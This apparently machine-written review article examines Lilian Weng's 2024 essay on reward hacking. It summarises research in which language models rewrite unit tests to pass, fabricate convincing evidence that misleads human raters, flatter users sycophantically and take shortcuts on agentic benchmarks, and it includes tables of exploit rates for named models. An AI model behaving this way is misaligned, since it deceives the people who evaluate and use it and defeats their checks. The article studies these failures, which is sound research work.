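# Lilian Weng's "Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning"

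## The essay, its author and its use as a reference

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its designers defined or measured success, without doing the task they intended. Lilian Weng's *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, published on 28 November 2024, is a long survey essay on the subject. Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines the term, collects examples, explains why the problem arises and reviews experiments on it, from simulated robots and video games to the large language models that power chatbots.

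The essay appeared on Lil'Log, the blog where Weng has kept what she calls her "learning notes" since 2017. She puts the reading time at 37 minutes and lists 27 references. She begins with the design of reward functions and image classifiers that learn the wrong cue, then defines reward hacking and gives examples and causes. The long middle part covers simulated environments, language models that learn from human ratings, language models that grade other models, and hacks that develop through feedback while a model is in use. The last part is about whether hacking carries over to new tasks and, briefly, about remedies.

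OpenAI did not publish the essay. According to VOI's *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI*, Weng had been vice president of research and safety, had spent almost seven years at the company (the first two on robotics), and would work there until 15 November. The essay came out thirteen days later. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that she had also headed the safety systems team, where Johannes Heidecke succeeded her in 2024. According to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, she co-founded Thinking Machines Lab after OpenAI with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She stepped down in July 2026 because of her health, then rejoined OpenAI to work on using AI to build better AI, the same article reports.

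### Rewards, proxies and human feedback

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train an agent, a program that observes a situation and acts on it. A reward function assigns a number to what happens. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to raise the total reward over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function is the agent's only statement of the task, so anything the designers wanted but left out of it has no direct influence on what the agent learns.

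Designers can seldom write what they want (the true reward) as a formula, so they use a score they can compute (the proxy reward) instead. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if a change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable if no change can.

The usual first example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the agent also earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to steer in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and did not finish the race. Skalse and colleagues open with this example too and credit it to a 2016 account by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Their paper also circulates under the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

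Weng describes the points for the blocks as a shaping reward, meaning a bonus that designers add to help an agent learn faster. Earlier in the essay she gives a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues on which bonuses are safe, and although she does not apply it to the boat, it shows what went wrong. Give every state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pay a bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ of

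$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

A bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose that $\Phi$ measures progress along the track and that $\gamma = 1$. The boat then loses as much bonus going back over a stretch as it gained going forward, so a full circle earns no net bonus. The green blocks gave reward on every lap, with no penalty for going back. Weng's examples include a simulated cyclist with the same problem. It was rewarded for getting closer to a goal but lacked the penalty for moving away that this formula adds, so it could ride in tiny circles around the goal.

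Weng writes that the discounted sum of these bonuses "ends up being 0". That is true for the closed loop just described but not in general. Over an endless run with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, the intermediate terms cancel and the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Her conclusion still holds because the agent's actions can't change that value.

With language models the designers' difficulty is greater, since nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. The standard response is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the usual version the predicted probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between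 their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. In the third step developers adjust the language model itself, now the policy $\pi_\theta$, so that its answers score well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the objective as

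$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this training began, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Weng separates three kinds of reward in this process. The gold reward represents what developers want. The human reward is the feedback they can collect from individual raters, who work under time pressure, contradict one another and make mistakes. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which inherits the raters' errors and adds some of its own. Because training optimizes only the proxy reward, a model can go wrong by exploiting the reward model's errors or by producing answers that people misjudge.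 Repairing the reward model would not help with the second problem.

### How Weng frames the problem

Weng presents reward hacking as a practical problem that had recently become urgent, because language models now took on a broad range of tasks and RLHF had become the default way to train them. She found it "pretty concerning" that models altered unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) to pass coding tasks and gave answers that echoed a user's preferences. She thought such behavior was probably "one of the major blockers" to deploying more autonomous AI. Her opinion deserves some weight because she had run a safety team at a leading developer, but she cites no product that a company delayed or withdrew because of reward hacking.

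Her second claim is that past work had been "quite theoretical" and had mostly defined reward hacking or demonstrated that it exists. "Quite theoretical" fits her own bibliography less well than the rest of the claim. Much of the work she reviews is experimental, including studies that vary the size of a reward model or the capability of an agent and measure the effect on the true reward.

Weng adds that research on practical remedies was limited, especially for language models, and calls for more. She hoped to cover remedies in a separate post, and her survey of them here is short and, she acknowledges, not exhaustive. Wang and colleagues list relevant work, already available at the time, that she omits. Thomas Coste and colleagues had proposed combining several reward models to limit overoptimization, in which true quality starts to fall as the proxy score rises. Lichang Chen and colleagues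 had proposed a reward model called ODIN to reduce hacking in RLHF. Both groups presented their results at conferences earlier in 2024. Weng also omits a 2024 paper on rule-based rewards that she co-authored. The literature on remedies was thin, but there was more of it than the essay suggests. Many more of the methods that Wang and colleagues describe date from 2025 and 2026.

### Citations, teaching and criticism

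Researchers usually cite the essay as a general reference. Wang and colleagues cite it once, in their introduction, as one of three sources for a sentence about the new and systemic risks of reward hacking in modern models. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) lists it in its bibliography.

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, cites the essay once, alongside three other sources, and only to support the statement that reward hacking is a fundamental challenge. The next sentence defines reward hacking without a reference, but it follows Weng's definition almost phrase by phrase and ends with the same words, "completing the task as designed". The survey then suggests four remedies. Three match approaches that Weng reviews and come from the same research groups: detecting hacking as an anomaly, separating feedback from the action it concerns, and auditing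 the data used to train reward models. These similarities do not prove that the survey drew on the essay, but they are better evidence of use than the citation.

Other recent works do not rely on Weng's essay. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both base their accounts of reward hacking on the paper by Skalse and colleagues, a 2020 catalogue of examples by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues, to which Weng herself traces the concept. Authors who need a source for the definition can cite these works directly rather than a blog post that surveys them.

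The essay has a clearer role in teaching. *Reasoning & Reward Hacking* (2025), a set of lecture slides dated 1 December 2025 from a course called Trustworthy AI, lists Weng's essay first and ninth in its references. One slide, headed "Types of reward hacking", shows seven terms: reward hacking, reward corruption, reward tampering, specification gaming, objective robustness, goal misgeneralization and reward misspecification. Weng gives the same seven in the same order, each with the same source, and treats them all as forms of reward hacking, a breadth that some researchers dispute. The matching selection suggests that the slide drew on her essay, since the field has no agreed set of seven. The matching order adds little evidence because both lists are chronological.

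Published criticism of the essay as a whole is hard to find. *SRC07 — Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a one-page source assessment on a GitHub site, rates the essay's reliability "Medium-High" and notes that it was not peer reviewed. It bases the rating partly on the claim that Weng "is VP of Research at OpenAI", which had not been true for sixteen months.

The essay has some small citation errors that peer review would probably have caught. For a well-known study of a classifier that used background snow to tell wolves from huskies, Weng gives the date as 2024 in her text but 2016 in her reference list. She also gives two dates, 2023 and 2024, for a paper on language models that revise their own essays. Entry 14 in the list has no author or year, and the list omits some works she discusses, such as the robotics games of Bansal and colleagues. These errors don't damage her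 arguments, but anyone who takes a citation from the essay should look up the original.

### A later survey with one explanation

Wang and colleagues, of the Fudan NLP Group, published their survey in April 2026, seventeen months after Weng's essay. It draws on more than 220 works. They propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain the whole range of failures by one mechanism, in which three forces act together. Weng collects causes from several authors but does not try to unify them.

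The first is compression. People want many things from an answer, including truth, tone and safety, but training reduces them to a single score. Quite different answers therefore end up with the same score; a flawed evaluator might rate a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. The second is amplification. Training strongly optimizes for high scores, so where a fabricated argument is easier to produce than a proof, the policy shifts toward fabrication. The third is co-adaptation. When developers keep updating the evaluator and the policy against each other, the updates can leave both with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

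In their notation $r^\star(x,y)$ is the true reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\tilde r(x,y)$ is the proxy, and the proxy gap is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^\star(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

Reward hacking is then a systematic shift of the model's outputs toward answers with a high $\tilde r$ and a falling $r^\star$. Wang and colleagues sort the results into four levels by what the model exploits. At the lowest level, the model inflates surface features such as length or flattery. At the second, it produces reasoning that looks sound but did not lead to the answer. At the third, it exploits the grader's weaknesses, and at the highest, it interferes with the surrounding software, for instance by rewriting the tests that check its work. They expect models to move to higher levels as they become more capable.

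The hypothesis organizes known results well and connects things that Weng treats in separate sections, but it is weaker as a theory. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of optimizing through such a bottleneck, but they don't derive this claim, and they offer no way to measure how much compression a given reward model involves. Their survey also presents co-adaptation, the joint updating of evaluator and policy, as both a cause of hacking and a family of remedies. On their account, the outcome depends on whether the loop includes enough fresh human judgment or deliberate adversarial pressure to prevent hacking, but the hypothesis alone doesn't specify how much of either is enough.

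The later survey also covers more kinds of training and models. It includes training in which another AI supplies the ratings, and training in which a program checks the final answer, a method that spread after Weng wrote her essay. It also includes image generators and models that handle pictures and text together. For example, a model trained to draw a box around an object can raise its hit rate by drawing the box around the entire image, without locating anything. The survey also contains errors, such as crediting a finding on flattery to Carson Denison and colleagues but giving the reference number of a different paper. Weng covers classical reinforcement learning at much greater length. She also describes individual experiments over several paragraphs, where Wang and colleagues often use one sentence, so a newcomer can learn from her essay how researchers set up a study and what they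 measured.

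## What counts as reward hacking and why agents do it

Weng defines reward hacking as earning a high reward without learning the intended behavior or completing the task. She counts the seven terms she lists from earlier papers as forms of it.

Most of the terms overlap. Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal statement of an objective but not its purpose. Reward misspecification is the designers' mistake of writing a reward function that does not match what they want. Reward corruption means that the reward an agent observes differs from the true one, for instance because of a faulty sensor. Reward tampering means that the agent interferes with the reward. Objective robustness and goal misgeneralization are two names for the same problem, in which an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used the older name,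 objective robustness, in an earlier version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Weng divides reward hacking into two types. In the first, the environment or the goal is misspecified, so the agent gets a high reward for behavior nobody wanted. The second is reward tampering, where the agent changes the code that computes the reward or alters the code's inputs. She notes that some authors treat tampering separately, but she prefers the broader concept that includes it. Skalse and colleagues also count tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They find the boundary imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering like any other behavior, if the environment's state records its effects.

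One of Weng's examples could be classed as either misspecification or tampering. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. This is misspecification if the fault lay in rewarding the appearance of a grasp, and tampering if the hand altered the information used to determine the reward. Other papers also define reward hacking differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses "specification gaming" as the broad term and reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at a reward or measurement mechanism. Anyone comparing rates of hacking across papers has to check which definition each one uses.

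### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralization is the one idea on the list that doesn't belong there. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the goal exactly. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they later put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They also tried a level whose end wall the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, which suggests it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

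Weng writes that this kind of failure happens when the proxy reward differs from the true reward, $R' \neq R$. The notation comes from the paper, but there $R$ is both the training reward and the intended objective, and $R'$ is the objective that the agent appears to pursue, though it was never rewarded according to $R'$. Langosco and colleagues state that the failure can occur "even if the reward function is perfectly specified", and they distinguish the two problems by how well the agent scores on its training reward. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on it, while the CoinRun agent scored poorly. The CoinRun failure therefore doesn't meet Weng's definition of reward hacking, which requires a high reward.

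The distinction affects which remedy works. Rewriting the reward in CoinRun would not have helped, because the reward was already correct. Varying the training levels did help, and generalization improved greatly when just 2% of them had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level. Weng correctly reports that random placement helps, but this fits badly with her explanation, because moving the coin doesn't change the reward function.

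It still makes some sense to discuss the two together. Langosco and colleagues accept that misspecification can produce similar failures when designers choose a proxy that works in training but fails elsewhere. Weng adds a fair warning that real cases will seldom be as obvious as an agent running past a coin.

### Two formal definitions

Weng gives no formal definition of hacking, although she could have taken one from Skalse and colleagues. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

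$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

No reward function is hackable with respect to itself, so this definition excludes CoinRun, where the training reward and the true reward were the same.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of any two sets of rooms, so it is not hackable even though it leaves out the kitchen.

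That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. One policy might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The two-room proxy gives them 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Randomizing lets an agent adjust those frequencies slightly in many directions, and outside those two cases, some adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies are considered. With a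 finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies exist for any true reward as long as the policies differ in what they do.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a hackable proxy is only one that an agent could exploit, and the proof doesn't estimate how likely that is. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely.

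Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that fits practice better. They start from a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before RLHF. A reward $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for $R$ if the two have a positive correlation over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimizing $\tilde R$ produces a policy $\pi$ with

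$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

The first condition rules out absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second sets a threshold, so a mediocre result isn't automatically a hack. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues found that, as expected, the correlation held under the base policy but broke down under optimization, and the true reward fell below its starting level. The definition's weakness is that what counts as hacking depends on the base policy. An agent that exploits an obvious loophole but still beats a very poor base policy is hacking under Weng's definition but not under this one.

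### Why proxies fail

Weng's general explanation is Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. She cites Scott Garrabrant's division of the law into four variants and describes each in a line, without examples. Everyday ones are easy to find:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for noise. The applicant with the best exam score is probably able, but probably had a lucky day as well.
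- Extremal: optimization leads into unusual conditions where the measure and the goal come apart. People who exercise more tend to be healthier, but eighteen hours a day would ruin anyone's health.
- Causal: the measure goes along with the goal but does not bring it about. Holding a match to a thermometer doesn't warm the house.
- Adversarial: other people learn what is being measured and exploit it for their own ends, as when website owners buy links because a search engine ranks pages by links.

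The regressional variant is usually the mildest, because the top scorer is often still the best choice, even though its score overstates how good it is. The other three variants can make further optimization useless or harmful.

For reinforcement learning, Weng summarizes the causes given by Amodei and colleagues in 2016. The agent's view of the world is incomplete, so a cleaning robot rewarded when its camera shows no mess could face the wall. Complex systems give the agent more ways to hack the reward, especially when it can run code that changes its environment. Some goals are abstract, and a reward function with many inputs may end up depending on only a few of them. Training also maximizes the reward, which tends to expose errors in the reward function. Finally, some rewards create feedback loops. An advertisement that gets a few early clicks is shown more often and gets more clicks,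 until it crowds out better ones.

Weng also notes that in a fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions are consistent with any observed behavior. Some differ only trivially, since doubling every reward changes no decision, but others would lead to different behavior in situations that have not come up yet. This ambiguity makes hacking hard to notice more than it causes it, and the same applies to goal misgeneralization. When the coin was always at the right-hand end, observers could not tell from the agent's behavior whether it was pursuing the coin or just running right.

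### A bonus that can't be farmed

Badly designed bonuses are the easiest cause for designers to fix. If the simulated cyclist in Weng's list earned a reward of 1 for every meter it moved closer to its goal, with no penalty for moving away, it could ride from 10 meters away to 8 meters, earn 2, ride back, and repeat the loop indefinitely.

The potential-based bonus of Ng and colleagues, $F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, removes the net reward for riding in a loop. If the potential $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal and $\gamma = 1$, riding from distance 10 to distance 8 earns $-8 - (-10) = 2$ and riding back earns $-10 - (-8) = -2$, so the loop nets 0.

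When $\gamma$ is below 1, a loop no longer nets exactly 0. Over $n$ steps the discounted sum of the bonuses is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and one step each way, the cyclist's loop earns a total bonus of $0.81 \times (-10) + 10 = 1.9$. A cyclist who stays put at 10 meters for two steps also earns 1.9. The total depends only on where the agent starts, where it ends up and how long it takes, so circling gains nothing over waiting. Weng's next formula correctly gives the best achievable value with the bonus as the original value minus $\Phi(s)$. This contradicts her claim that the sum is 0, because the two values differ wherever the potential isn't 0.

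### Do more capable agents hack more?

Weng expects reward hacking to become more common as models improve, because a more intelligent agent is better at finding flaws in a reward function. A weak agent may never find them, so its designers may wrongly conclude that the reward is sound. Her main evidence is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022).

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies across four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID, the video game Riverraid and insulin dosing for diabetes. The proxies had three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights, for instance by penalizing harsh acceleration too little. A proxy with an ontological flaw uses a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a scope flaw measures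 only part of the system, such as speed near one junction. They trained agents of varying capability on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

| What increased | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, by two to four orders of magnitude | All four | Generally rose | Fell for five of the nine proxies |
| Precision of control over acceleration | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
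| Rate of testing for infection | COVID | About the same | Fell slightly |
| Training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |

For four of the five harmful proxies, the fall was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway and earned reward for average speed. Smaller models merged, slowing the other cars a little. Models above a certain size stopped on the ramp and never merged, which kept the highway traffic fast but left their own passengers stuck. Weng does not mention these jumps, though they are the best support for her warning about weak agents, since the smaller models' results showed no sign of the problem. She also reports that better observations improved the proxy reward, but Pan and colleagues found no clear effect on it.

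Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs per agent and found hacking even where it was strongly positive, so a positive correlation doesn't rule out hacking. But their count of five harmful proxies partly depends on what they chose as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, larger models did worse only because the true reward was the cost of treatment. They lowered the patient's medical risk, which was the proxy, and many doctors would call that a success. In Riverraid, a larger model raised both the proxy and the true reward when the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible.

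Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of small grid-based safety tests into text for language models. One is a boat race that rewards the agent for stepping onto arrow tiles, though the aim is to complete laps. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single tile and scored 9.4. The larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 24.1, so the hack yielded less proxy reward than completing laps. The prompts did not state the goal, so some failures are easier to excuse. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the proxy rewards. Training widened the gap between the proxy and true rewards, and using a larger model did not close it.

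Results from frontier models are mixed too. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces figures from a June 2025 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The rate of hacking was 80% under the original instructions and ranged from 70% to 95% under four others. A request not to cheat left it at 80%. These rates are high, but they come from varying the instructions, not the model, so they provide little evidence about how capability affects hacking. Of the later comparisons that Rogero collects, two found more hacking in more capable models, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. A third found less. Rogero's refusal to claim a clear upward trend is somewhat more credible because Rogero wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

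Thaman's more detailed benchmark gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step jobs, such as searching logs or building a data pipeline, that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. A run could use a shortcut and still be correct, so the exploit rate measures the model's behavior rather than the loss of true reward that Pan and colleagues measured. Each job had a harder variant with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. The table shows eight of the models.

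| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Capability alone can't explain these numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 succeeded almost equally often, but only o3 took shortcuts on the standard tasks. Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%), and R1-Zero's was 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). Thaman calls this only an association,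 because the models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always come with a high exploit rate, since the Claude 4.5 models were trained with it too.

Exploit rates were higher on the harder variants for all 13 models, although the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models were too small to be individually significant. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. A more capable model may be better at finding a shortcut, as Weng argues, but it can also finish more tasks without one. On a fixed set of tasks, the second effect could outweigh the first and lower the exploit rate, which would rise again when developers gave the model harder tasks.

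## How language models exploit human and machine judges

The score for a chatbot's answer depends on judgment, unlike a video game's score, which follows fixed rules. Weng distinguishes three rewards: the gold reward (what developers want), the human reward (what raters approve) and the proxy reward (the reward model's score). Judgment can fail in two places, because the human reward can differ from the gold reward and the proxy reward can differ from the human reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a matching division in experiments that Weng reviews.

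Human raters tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model errs because it learns from a limited set of comparisons and has to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A human rater would notice the padding but might still accept an invented statistic.

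### Optimizing a reward model too far

Gao and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from the reward model. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter model, which they call the gold reward model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model. The gold model stands in for human labelers, and Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend. Weng instead describes the model as approximating what developers want.

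They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy's weights never change. Reinforcement learning does change them. For both methods, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$ measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. The gold score, set to 0 at the start, followed

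$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting each law to the data, separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. For best-of-$n$ sampling the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each distance corresponds to a number of samples. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the law gives:

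| Distance $d$ | Samples needed | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Picking the best of 22,000 answers is therefore no better than picking the best of 6, even though the proxy score is much higher. Gao and colleagues proposed this law based on runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it later held in a run with 60,000.

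Under the second law, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ sampling did for a similar rise or fall in the gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could be optimized further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

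Weng correctly reports that Gao and colleagues found the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without a penalty. The proxy score was higher, which widened the gap between the two scores, so Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. Weng omits their warning that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. The omission is significant because the penalty is a standard part of RLHF.

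Weng also writes that larger policies "overoptimize less", which the paper contradicts. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The larger policy differed only in gaining less from optimization, because it started with a better score. The paper tested only two sizes, so the evidence is weak either way.

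Removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. Using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, the paper found that the scaling law for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Wrong answers that people approve

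Wen and colleagues studied raters' errors on tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed every test, with an average of 34 tests per problem. The researchers showed people outputs from 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

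| Task and training reward | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

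Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. Guessing between two answers would give a 50% error rate, so the freelancers did only slightly better than chance before the training and, in one run, worse than chance after it.

The trained models still invented evidence, but people now found it more convincing. Their arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied on tests they wrote themselves, which the programs could pass. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

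Weng attributes all of this to a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, but only one run used that reward model. The programming experiment had no reward model. A program earned 1 for passing the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this rule after a pilot study in which people mostly wrote a few simple tests. It correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The rule therefore imitated a hurried reviewer well, but the programming result is not evidence about reward models trained on human votes.

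The time limits also kept raters from checking answers properly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need more than ten minutes to read. Raters often face this problem, but the effect the study found might be much smaller if they had more time.

### Sycophancy

Models can also win approval through sycophancy, the tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this tendency in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to like it. They often apologized when a user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants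 often went along with a user who named the wrong author of a poem, even when they could name the right one.

To find out whether human ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then used the features to predict which answer raters chose. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, but they were also more likely to choose a more truthful one. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though its exact rank depended on how they ran the analysis. Weng overstates this result when she calls matching beliefs "the most predictive factor".

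Optimizing against such ratings had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Best-of-$n$ sampling with the same reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy. The reward model's scores also depended heavily on how a correction was written. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. These sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because a reward model had selected each from 4,096 attempts.

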